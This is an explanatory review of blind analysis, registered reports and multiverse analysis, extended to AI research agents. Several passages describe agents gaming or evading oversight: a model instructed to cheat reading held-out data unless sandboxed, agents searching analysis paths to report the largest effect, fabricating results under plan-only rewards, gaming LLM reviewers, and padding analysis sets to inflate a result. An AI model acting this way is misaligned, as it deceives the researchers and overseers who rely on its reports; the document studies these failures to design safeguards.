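| After removing readings from a faulty cuff | 2.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
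| After adjusting for age | 2.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

With the offset alone, she can't aim for 5, because she doesn't know which displayed number corresponds to it. But she can see that removing the faulty readings raised the estimate by 0.6. If she wants a large effect, as a p-hacker does, she can keep every change that raises the number. The secret sign prevents this, because she can't tell whether a move from 5.3 to 4.7 means a larger drop or a smaller one. Once she has fixed the analysis, the program undoes both steps: (4.9 − 7.3) / −1 = 2.4. Until then, it must also hide the p-value and the average for each group, since either would reveal the answer.

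The secret sign can interfere with estimating measurement errors. KTeV had to remove it early to finish its estimates, but kept the offset until a week before announcing the result.

Measurements of the muon's magnetism, known as muon g−2, depend on two frequencies. At Brookhaven, two groups analysed one frequency each, with separate secret offsets, and combined their results only after both had finished. The later experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, returned to Dunnington's idea of hiding a property of the equipment. Its clock ran at a frequency known only to two people outside the collaboration, so the analysts could not convert its ticks exactly into seconds.

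A program can also hide or shuffle labels. In a drug trial, it might reassign "drug" and "placebo" among the patients at random. The researcher chooses her exclusions and adjustments on the shuffled data, where any apparent benefit must be due to chance, and then the program restores the true labels. But she can't see real differences between the groups that ought to affect the analysis, such as how many patients left the trial because of side effects. Inside Higher Ed reported that Robert MacCoun, a law professor, and Saul Perlmutter, a physicist, proposed in *Nature* in 2015 that biologists, psychologists and social scientists adopt blind analysis, including methods that obscure labels.

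When the result is a count, researchers can hide it by mixing in false signals. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons released by neutrinos from the Sun. For its second measurement, the collaboration added an unknown number of neutrons from another source to its data and removed an unknown share of all events, between 20 and 40 per cent. The final result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, close to the 5.09 million of the first measurement. The analysts could not have aimed for the earlier figure, so the agreement is better evidence that both results are right.

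False signals can also test whether researchers would recognise a real one. In September 2010 a small team secretly made LIGO's gravitational-wave detectors register a fake merger of two massive objects. The collaboration found the signal and prepared a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. An operator could similarly plant an effect in an agent's data to check that a cautious pipeline can still detect real effects.

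### Keeping the data away from an agent

These methods depend on good faith. Klein and Roodman designed their advice for unintentional bias and say that blind analysis cannot remove intentional bias. An agent that has the raw data can get around a secret offset by calculating the true result with a line of code, so the operator has to withhold the data as well.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a way to hide results until the analysis is fixed when an agent tries to improve a machine learning model. Before the agent writes any code, a controlling program generates a harness, a fixed script that sets which data the agent's code receives and which statistical test follows. The agent's code then runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer whose data folder contains only the exploration data. The held-out data are absent,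 so neither the code nor any program it starts can open them. The harness loads the held-out data and runs the test only after the code has produced a model and the system has frozen it. Each hypothesis gets its own portion of held-out data, so what the agent learns from one test cannot help it pass the next.

For each held-out example, the harness compares the new model's error with the baseline's. If the models were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The harness therefore flips the sign of randomly chosen differences, repeats this many times, and calculates the share of repeats that favour the new model at least as strongly as the actual results do. That share is the p-value, and the agent has no part in calculating it.

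Sargsyan tested the sandbox by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write programs and telling it where the held-out file was. One prompt gave ordinary instructions. The other rewarded only accuracy on the held-out data and told the model to load any such data it could find. The model wrote 50 programs for each prompt on each of two datasets. Every working program written under the second prompt read the file when there was no sandbox, and none could read it inside the sandbox. Programs written under the ordinary prompt never tried to read it. The experiment shows that the sandbox works against a model instructed to cheat, but not how often agents would cheat without such instructions.

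Hiding the data achieves little if the test is faulty. Sargsyan's original harness used a common test that treated overlapping parts of the data as independent. That test reported a difference between equally good models 37 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for the new test. On a small dataset about wine, the old test found three of five proposed improvements significant and the new test found none. At least one of the three does help, so the new test missed a real improvement. On a larger dataset, the new test found all three real improvements and rejected both useless changes. Testing each hypothesis on a separate portion of the held-out data uses it up quickly, since an agent with 100 hypotheses can use only 1 per cent for each.

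The system's controlling program also doesn't use the sandbox yet. In the case studies, the harness passed the agent's code only the exploration data, but nothing stopped that code from opening other files. A sandbox can't hide a public dataset either. The wine data come with a popular Python library, so a program can rebuild the held-out part without touching the hidden file, and a model may remember public data from its training. None of the test programs rebuilt the data, but they had little reason to, because they already knew where the file was. Sargsyan's design also doesn't stop an agent from choosing a weak baseline. A separate part of the system limits false discoveries over many tests.

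### Reanalysing 324 finance papers

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, restricted what agents could see or do at certain stages of a much larger project. They used agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to reanalyse 324 papers about 13 natural experiments, which are events, such as a new state law, that affect some companies and not others. Researchers often use the same event to study many outcomes, which gives them many chances to find a result by luck.

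For most papers, an agent first rebuilt the data from the original databases. It could check its work against the paper's sample sizes and descriptive statistics, but was not allowed to regress any outcome on the treatment, so it could not estimate the event's effect. Another agent then tried to reproduce the paper's main estimate. If its result did not match the published figure, an auditing agent looked for errors, and had to write down each suspected error before calculating how much it changed the result.

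Next, an agent listed the choices that could affect the result, typically 26 per paper. Another agent rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid. It combined the defensible options for the four to eight most important choices into a grid, typically of 192 analyses, and fixed the statistical test. An agent estimated the alternatives, 62,409 in all, only after the grid and the test were fixed.

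The agents reproduced 128 of 305 main estimates (42 per cent), where an estimate counted as reproduced if it had the same sign as the original, p of at most 0.10 and a size within about 25 per cent of the original. Across the grids, an average of 25 per cent of analyses supported the published claim, meaning that they gave the same sign with p below 0.10. For 23 per cent of the claims, no analysis did. The sign alone matched more often, in an average of 68 per cent of analyses.

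In 16 per cent of the papers Gao and Xiao examined, a single choice in the analysis could decide the result. For one paper about a state law, they compared three accepted methods of estimating the law's effect. All the analyses using one method supported the paper's claim, but only 2 per cent of those using another did.

The 25 per cent figure does not mean that three-quarters of the claims are false. A real effect can lose significance when an analysis adds noise, and some failures were probably the agents' fault. Where sample sizes were known, 87 per cent of the claims the agents could not reproduce had a sample that differed in size from the original by more than 1 per cent. The agents reproduced 15 of the 18 claims for which they found the authors' data or code. Even among reproduced claims, an average of only 41 per cent of analyses supported the published result.

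The blinding was also incomplete. The ban on estimating effects was an instruction in the agents' prompts, which is weaker than removing the data, as Sargsyan's sandbox does. The agent that built the grid had already seen the published and reproduced main estimates, so it might have favoured options that would overturn or protect a result. In 259 papers it left out at least one of the authors' own choices, but restoring these raised average support only from 23 to 26 per cent, so the exclusions explain little of the low support.

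### What blinding leaves open

Hiding the result of one dataset does not hide what the analyst already knows about the subject. When a secret offset is added to a physicist's results, she can't steer the analysis towards the accepted value, even though she knows it. But an agent reanalysing a famous study may already know which analysis choices gave which results. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the models' training data probably included most of the papers and some published critiques of them, and that they cannot tell recall from independent analysis. Using data the models have not seen would help more than a better sandbox.

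Researchers also find errors after the results are revealed. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. They advise deciding in advance how to handle these errors and stating in the paper which steps came after the reveal. A team at the University of California, Irvine, tested the law of gravity without knowing the exact mass of one of its weights. It published its original result even though it later improved the analysis.

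But if researchers look for errors after unblinding only when the result disappoints them, they bring back the bias that blinding removed. Agents face a similar problem. In Gao and Xiao's project, auditing agents found errors that made the estimates unreliable in 49 papers, after other agents had estimated the grids. An operator could have a second agent check the code for errors without telling it the result, and keep both versions of the code in the trace log.

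Exploratory work is harder to blind, because a researcher who doesn't know what she is looking for can't hide it in advance. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was searching for a rare decay and spent his time reducing background noise, because an earlier experiment had suggested that any signal would be tiny. Another laboratory then found a signal about 100 times larger than the earlier experiment had suggested. The physicist could have seen it in his own data on the first day.

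One solution is to explore a small part of the data freely and hide the rest. LIGO used 10 per cent of its data to develop one search and then left that part out of the final result. An agent could run any analysis it liked on such a sample, provided it could not access the other 90 per cent. This works less well when the data are scarce, since a rare event may not appear in the sample.

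## What happens when work is judged before its results are known?

Blind analysis hides a result only until the researchers have finalized their analysis. If they then find no effect, they can still abandon the study, and a journal can still reject it. Both are less likely if the journal accepts the study for publication before anyone has seen the result.

### The fate of 221 experiments

Measuring publication bias requires knowing about the studies that nobody published. Ten published trials that all favour a drug are strong evidence if researchers ran only those ten, but weak evidence if they ran 200. Published papers offer indirect clues, such as small studies reporting larger effects than big ones, but small studies may differ in other ways that could explain the larger effects. Researchers can search for unpublished dissertations and conference papers, but they will miss many studies,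 and the ones they find may be unpublished because they are poor.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, avoided these problems by starting with all 249 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. TESS is an American programme that pays for survey experiments on representative samples of the public. Every proposal has to pass peer review and have enough statistical power, so a null result is unlikely to mean that the study was bad or too small. The researchers searched for papers based on the experiments and emailed the investigators of more than 100 for which they found none. They analysed 221 experiments, leaving out seven that had appeared as book chapters and 21 whose results or publication status they could not establish.

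| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (most hypotheses supported) | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Null (most hypotheses not supported) | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |

Strong results were about three times as likely to be published as null ones, mostly because investigators were less likely to write up null results. Among the experiments they did write up, 59 per cent of those with null results and 64 per cent of those with strong results were published.

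Journals may still be partly to blame, because investigators anticipate what journals will accept. Franco and colleagues received detailed replies from 26 investigators who had found null results and written no paper. Fifteen had given up because they believed null results could not be published, and nine had prioritized other projects. Two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses with data from smaller, less representative samples.

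The categories depend on how investigators described their own results, so some of the "strong" results may be partly due to p-hacking. Survey experiments are also only a small part of social science, but Franco and colleagues think the bias is at least as bad elsewhere, because the researchers they studied had won competitive grants for their data and so had more reason than most to publish whatever they found.

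### Two stages of review

A registered report goes through peer review twice. In stage 1, the researchers send the journal their introduction, their proposed methods and analyses, and any pilot data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the method is sound, and they can ask for changes before the study is run. If they are satisfied, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, even if the study finds no effect. The researchers then run the study and add the results. In stage 2, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data. The journal can still reject a paper that departed from its plan.

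*Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a textbook chapter, quotes Michael Mahoney's 1976 recommendation that journals publish any study that asks an important question in a meaningful way. Mahoney had found that reviewers were too easily swayed by results. Chris Chambers independently reached the same conclusion and introduced registered reports at the journal *Cortex* in 2013. Chambers (2020) describes the aim as making results a "dead currency" in evaluating quality.

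Ordinary preregistration also fixes the plan, but it leaves researchers with the same reasons to abandon a null result. In-principle acceptance removes the reason fifteen of the TESS investigators gave for abandoning theirs. However, Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, say from experience that preregistration and registered reports can easily double the length of a project.

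### Fewer positive results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported a paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the standard papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Null results are more common in registered reports than in standard papers, and replications explain only a little of the difference. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, often because someone doubts them, and this could produce more null results in any format. Allen and Mehler counted 296 hypotheses in 113 registered reports from psychology and biomedicine, and the data failed to support 60.5 per cent of them. The figure was 66.0 per cent for replications and 54.5 per cent for new research.

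Other kinds of selection are harder to rule out. Researchers who choose registered reports may be more careful than average or may have riskier hypotheses. Those who expect a null result have a particular reason to want acceptance in advance, while those confident of a striking result may skip the format to save time. Because the studies were not randomly assigned to a format, the 52-point gap does not measure the effect of registered reports.

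Comparisons between more similar papers have found smaller gaps. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each registered report with two standard papers. On average, the registered reports at least partly supported 46 per cent of their hypotheses, and the standard papers 78 per cent. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, matched sport science papers by journal and year, and found rates of 54 per cent for registered reports and 79 per cent for standard papers. When they counted only each paper's first hypothesis, as Scheel and colleagues had, the rates were 70 and 86 per cent. With only ten registered reports, that difference could easily be chance. These studies cover different fields and count support differently, so it isn't clear how much matching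 explains the smaller gaps.

The 96 per cent figure is suspicious even without a comparison. If researchers run one honest test of each hypothesis and publish every result, then

share of positive results = prior × power + (1 − prior) × 0.05

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with power 0.8 would produce only 80 per cent positive results. Reaching 96 per cent would require average power of at least 0.96, far above what reviews of psychology have found. Selective publication, flexible analysis or hypotheses written after the results must therefore account for a good part of the 96 per cent rate. By contrast, honest studies with power 0.9 would produce 44 per cent positive results if about 46 per cent of their hypotheses were true, a plausible share.

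Registered reports also seem to be better papers. In a 2021 study, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, with the largest advantages in the rigour of the methods and analysis. The differences in novelty and creativity were too small to distinguish from zero. The ratings are opinions about quality, and the same selection of authors and topics could explain some of the advantage.

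### A literature short of null results

Research agents learn from the published literature and search it for ideas, so they inherit its gaps. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56, where 0.36 comes from a 2015 project that repeated 100 studies. The paper's rough estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. A failed replication doesn't prove that a claim is false, so these figures probably overstate how much of the literature is wrong.

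Chauhan argues that an agent can widen the gap in three steps. A search for papers about a hypothesis tends to return those that support it. The model then summarises mixed evidence as more consistent than it is, and an automated reviewer rates the confident version higher. For example, psychologists once widely believed that self-control runs down with use, a theory called ego depletion. A large preregistered replication found little support for it. An agent that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose new treatments based on ego depletion, with real citations and no invented facts.

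To express the combined effect, Chauhan multiplies three factors, 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18. Nobody has measured these factors in a research agent, and Chauhan acknowledges that they are rounded guesses based on related findings. Elsewhere, Chauhan also multiplies by the null result gap and gets 1.22. That calculation partly counts publication bias twice, because the gap already includes it and the first factor is based partly on the bias that Franco and colleagues measured. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In one study that Chauhan cites, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the problems.

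*Dead Science Walking* proposes databases of null results that agents can search, benchmarks that penalise agents for relying on retracted papers, and a public statement of which literature an agent used. Registered reports would help fill such databases with null results from methods that reviewers approved in advance.

Agents might also add to the shortage. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a mathematical model in which greater use of AI produces more studies but also suppresses more null results. When AI does most of the research in the model, stronger suppression makes knowledge collapse more steeply. The suppression is an assumption of the model, so the result is a warning about what would follow from it, not evidence that it happens.

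### Paying an agent before the result

For an agent, the equivalent of in-principle acceptance would be a reward that the developer fixes before the experiment runs. Suppose running another analysis path costs the agent c, in time or computing power, and it earns b units of reward for each point of effect it reports. If its first two paths would give estimates x₁ and x₂, planning to run both and report the larger is worthwhile when

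b × (average of the larger of x₁ and x₂ − average of x₁) > c

Suppose a blood-pressure drug does nothing. Path A includes patients who missed doses, and path B leaves them out. By chance, each path shows either a benefit or a harm of 2 points, and the four combinations of results are equally likely.

| Path A | Path B | Reported by an agent that always uses A | Reported by an agent that picks the larger |
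|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| +2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | | 0 | +1 |

If each point of benefit earns 10 units of reward, the agent earns an average of 10 units by searching both paths and nothing by using only path A. Searching is therefore better for the agent whenever path B uses up less than 10 units of reward. With ten independent paths, the agent could report a benefit 99.9 per cent of the time, though real paths overlap.

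Now suppose the developer approves a plan that specifies path A and gives the agent a reward of 10 units for carrying it out, whatever the result. The agent gets 10 units in every row. Running path B as well would take more effort without increasing the reward, so the reward no longer gives the agent a motive to search.

Judging a study before its results are known works only if nothing else rewards the results. Registered reports don't fully remove such rewards for human researchers. O'Mahony found that registered reports, like standard papers, received more citations when more of their hypotheses were supported. A developer might stop rewarding an agent for its results in training, but if users then keep whichever agent finds the most effects, they will again favour agents that search for them. An agent that learned to search under an earlier reward may also keep doing so, because the new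 reward doesn't penalise it.

### Honest work on the wrong question

A fixed reward gives an agent no reason to discover anything true or important. An agent could propose an experiment with an excellent method that would produce a worthless answer, such as tossing a coin 10,000 times to see whether it lands heads about half the time.

An agent could also save effort by inventing the data. If the reward depends only on the approved plan, the agent earns the same amount whether it runs the experiment or fabricates the results. The developer would therefore have to withhold the reward until they had confirmed from a log of the agent's actions that it had carried out the plan, much as stage 2 reviewers of registered reports check that researchers followed theirs.

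Reviewers are supposed to reject trivial questions at stage 1, but this gives the agent an incentive to write proposals that please the reviewer. If the reviewer is a language model, the agent can try thousands of proposals and learn which features raise the score. The model may not be a very good reviewer to begin with. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, scientists ranked hypotheses, and language models used as judges matched their rankings less well than other people did.

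Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that automated evaluation of science is a problem of reward design. She examined 23 recent papers that link features a machine can detect, such as preregistration or reproducible code, to research quality. Researchers will put more effort into whichever features reviewers reward, and less into things that are harder to measure, such as better theory. She therefore thinks nobody can build a reviewer that can't be gamed, and disagrees with Baumann and colleagues, who want to halt AI reviewing until someone does.

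Hullman accepts automated checks for basic integrity problems, such as fake citations or missing files. She objects to using features like preregistration to decide which research is valuable, because this would penalise exploratory work and favour questions that are easy to specify in advance. She does not think it is enough to have people make the final decision, because they may rely too heavily on the automated flags. She wants developers to state what each signal is meant to indicate, how reviewers should use it, and how authors might exploit it. That would make the signals' weaknesses easier to debate, though agents could still exploit them. She draws on economic theory and problems in human science, and did not test how agents respond to reviewers.

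### Paying for forecasts or replications

A developer could instead reward an agent for predicting results accurately. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating her true belief. One example is

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the effect appears and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent believes that an effect has a 30 per cent chance of appearing. If it says 0.3, its average score is 1 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.79. If it exaggerates and says 0.9, the average falls to 0.43. Null results are worth as much as positive ones here, since a confident and correct prediction of no effect also scores close to 1.

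When an agent is scored on how well it forecasts an experiment's result, someone else has to run the experiment, or the agent could make the result match its forecast. The agent can also score well by choosing questions with obvious answers. To discourage that, the developer can subtract the score of a reference forecast, such as one from a panel of experts. The agent then gains only when it knows something the panel doesn't, which is closer to a discovery than answering an obvious question correctly.

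Another option is to reward a finding only after an independent team replicates it. Without a penalty for failed replications, this could reward agents simply for submitting many findings. If an agent tests enough false hypotheses to get 50 significant results, about one of those will replicate in the same direction by luck. If the developer gives 100 units of reward for a success and deducts 20 for a failure, submitting a finding is worthwhile only if it has more than a one-in-six chance of replicating. A false positive has about a 2.5 per cent chance and loses the agent 17 units on average, while a true effect tested with power 0.9 gains it an average of 88.

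An honest null result still earns nothing under this scheme, so the agent has a reason to leave it out. Replication is also an imperfect test of truth. Hullman points out that a machine learning method can beat its competitor every time because of leakage or a badly tuned baseline, while a real improvement may fail to replicate on a benchmark that is too small. In a calculation based on psychology studies, she found that knowing whether a replication had succeeded helped identify effects that were large relative to the noise, but not results that had the direction of the effect right.

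Replications also take time and money, so a developer training an agent could not afford to replicate every finding. The developer could replicate a random tenth of the findings and make the rewards and penalties ten times as large, which would leave the average reward unchanged. But individual rewards would vary much more, so the agent would probably need more training to learn from them.

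## What does running many defensible analyses reveal?

A registered report commits a researcher to one analysis before the results exist, so the results can't influence her choice. But an equally careful colleague might have chosen a different analysis and got a different answer. Researchers can find out whether the answer depends on that choice by giving the same data to many analysts, or by running many analyses themselves.

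### Many teams, one dataset

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the lowest estimate implies slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin, and the highest implies almost triple the odds.

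Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. For five of the hypotheses, between 21 and 37 per cent of teams reported a significant result. In a study by Breznau and colleagues (2022), 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The differences the organisers could identify between the analyses left 95.2 per cent of the variation unexplained, according to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026).

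Each of these studies examined one dataset, which the organisers may have picked because it left a lot of room for disagreement. The SCORE programme's robustness study (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) had at least five analysts reanalyse the data from each of 100 published papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Conclusions seem to be more stable than estimates. About three-quarters of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but only about a third of the new estimates came very close to the original.

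### Eight results from one trial

Few papers will ever be analyzed this way. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that a similar project in finance took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed a less laborious alternative called multiverse analysis, in which one researcher lists the reasonable options for each analytic choice, runs every combination and shows all the results.

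Suppose a trial compares a blood-pressure drug with a placebo. The researcher can keep or drop patients who missed doses, use the reading at week 12 or the average of three readings, and adjust for age or not. These three choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analysis paths. For simplicity, every estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1.5 points.

| Path | Patients who missed doses | Reading | Adjusted for age | Drop in blood pressure | p |
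|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Week 12 | No | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | Keep | Week 12 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| 3 | Keep | Average | No | 1.9 | 0.21 |
| 4 | Keep | Average | Yes | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 5 | Drop | Week 12 | No | 2.6 | 0.083 |
| 6 | Drop | Week 12 | Yes | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| 7 | Drop | Average | No | 3.3 | 0.028 |
| 8 | Drop | Average | Yes | 2.9 | 0.053 |

A paper that reported only path 7 would look convincing. The full table shows that path 7 gives the largest estimate and the only significant one. It also shows that dropping patients matters most, adding 1.4 points, while averaging the readings adds 0.7 and adjusting for age subtracts 0.4. Readers can therefore focus on whether the researcher should have dropped anyone. She probably shouldn't have, because side effects may make patients miss doses, and dropping those patients would mean the two groups are no longer comparable.

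Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed the specification curve to display and test such results. The researcher sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. They applied it to the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) report in *IPMAN* that the analysis had 1,728 specifications and that the claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

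The specification curve also comes with a joint test of whether the analyses together show an effect. The eight p-values in the table can't be combined as if they came from eight experiments, because all eight analyses use the same patients. Instead, the researcher takes a summary of the curve, such as the median estimate, here 2.05. She then shuffles the labels "drug" and "placebo" among the patients at random, runs all eight analyses again and records the new median. Shuffling removes any real effect of the drug but preserves the overlap between the analyses. If she does this 1,000 times and 150 of the shuffles give a median at least as far from zero as 2.05, the joint p-value is 0.15, which is weak evidence that the drug works.

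### AI agents as the analysts

AI agents make it much cheaper to run many analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, including the one about red cards. The agents ran on four language models, and each agent had to estimate a fixed quantity but could choose its own method. Some prompts were neutral, and others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Two more told the agent to search for supporting evidence, and the stronger one told it to find as much as possible by any means.

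Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the agents' four models, audited the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 67 per cent. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the most insistent prompt than under the sceptical one. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half the runs in which agents were told to search for support and less than a quarter of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

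Gao and Xiao, who also ran the reanalysis of 324 finance papers, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund. The agents tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed, and the experiment cost $1,558. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent a year. Both can be right, because the share price rose over the period. The choice of measure explained 95 per cent of the variation in the agents' answers about volume.

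Gao and Xiao then tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews from other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank by 80 to 99 per cent among those that settled on the same kind of measure, but mostly because they imitated the reports. For volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

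### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether giving agents opposing beliefs would lead them to opposing findings. They chose four disputed questions, which were whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received its opposite. All 160 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then picked one of its 100 models to report.

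On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams whose political views were on record. Human teams in favour of immigration gave an average estimate 0.028 higher than teams against it. That is a difference of 2.8 percentage points in the estimated change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72 per cent of the human gap.

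The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with support for welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained, so the agents' choices alone could produce a gap.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. One agent opposed to immigration took a small negative association as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. An agent in favour of immigration saw almost the same association, attributed it to differences between countries, and planned more models to control for them. Each step would look reasonable to a reader who saw only that step.

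The agents also differed in how they measured immigration. Those in favour of it more often counted recent arrivals, which tended to give positive results, while those against it more often counted the total foreign-born population, which tended to give negative ones.

A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone who wants a particular answer could do 100 runs for about $168 and publish the one that best supports it.

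The stated belief may not have caused the whole gap. The prompts also told agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible, and reminded them of their perspective at the start of every round. Each agent also had to fit 100 models, which gave it plenty to choose from. These features may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues. Neither using a different company's AI model nor fixing in advance the quantity that agents had to estimate made much difference.

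### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value (short for multiverse value), to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. A p-value concerns how the result might vary if the researcher repeated the same analysis on new data. The m-value concerns how it might vary if she ran a different analysis on the same data. The formula is

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

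where t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis path drawn at random from the acceptable ones. "Min" selects the smaller of the two probabilities, and doubling it allows for extreme results in either direction. If m is 0.05, the result is among the most extreme 5 per cent.

In the blood-pressure trial, one of the eight paths gives a drop of at least 3.3 points, so the m-value of path 7 is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, the lowest possible with eight paths. The most extreme path can reach 0.05 only if there are at least 40 paths.

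To estimate m for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used 60 agents, 20 with each of the two beliefs and 20 with no stated belief. They logged all of the roughly 6,000 models and kept the 4,392 that passed review. They then calculated the share of results at or below the reported one and the share at or above it, and doubled the smaller share. They call this procedure the Agentic Bootstrap. It cost about $100, and the same set of models can be reused for every published claim on the question.

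If the smaller share is q and the K models are independent, the standard error of m is 2√(q(1 − q)/K). With 4,392 models, an m-value of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.005. But an agent's 100 models resemble each other. If each of the 60 runs counted as only one independent model, the standard error would be 0.04, too large to distinguish 0.05 from 0.10. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

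Miao and colleagues applied the m-value to 897 analyses by the human teams, and 13.5 per cent scored below 0.05. About 5 per cent would have if the human results had been random draws from the agents' set. They regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used model types that no agent had tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents explored too little. Miao and colleagues also compared results by their Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, so a team that underestimated its standard error would get an extreme value without any selection.

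### Who chooses the paths?

An m-value, or a count of significant results, depends on which paths are in the set. Gao and Xiao built a second system in which agents, as in their finance study, listed and rated the options before any estimates existed. They used it on ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper, then repeated the process with another company's model. The two models reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one of the other four, 10 per cent of the first model's analyses supported the published claim, and 46 per cent of the second's did. The first model had required a control for trends that already differed between the groups, which the second never proposed.

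An agent can also make its headline result look typical by adding near-copies of the analysis that produced it. Suppose it adds ten versions of path 7, each with a slightly different rule for discarding implausible readings. Five give a drop of 3.2 points and five give 3.4, all significant. These versions add nothing new about the drug, but they raise the share of significant paths from 1 in 8 to 11 in 18, or 61 per cent. Six of the 18 paths now give a drop of at least 3.3 points, so the m-value of path 7 rises from 0.25 to 0.67.

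None of these studies tested agents that deliberately pad the list of analyses. Gao and Xiao's rating rules exclude redundant options, which should help, but their final count weights each remaining path equally, however closely it resembles another. Giving each major choice equal weight would make padding less effective. It would also help to have a separate agent, with nothing to gain from the result, draw up the list before any estimates exist.

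Reviewers can remove bad analyses from the set, but they may let many through. In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86 per cent) after another agent had checked them and repaired some of their errors. The reviewer was supposed to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend. It saw a summary of the chosen model, without the code or the other 99 models.

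Human experts judged 40 of the analyses from the same kind of summary, with three experts for each, and a majority passed 31 (78 per cent). The AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40 (70 per cent). If the AI had passed 86 per cent of this sample too, about 70 per cent agreement would be expected even if its verdicts had nothing to do with the experts'. Miao and colleagues used a measure of agreement better suited to high pass rates, and called the agreement moderate. The experts did not agree closely with each other either, so it is hard to say how many bad analyses passed review.

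Reading the code can catch errors that a summary doesn't show. In Gao and Xiao's ten assessments, agents that reviewed the code found five problems serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones.

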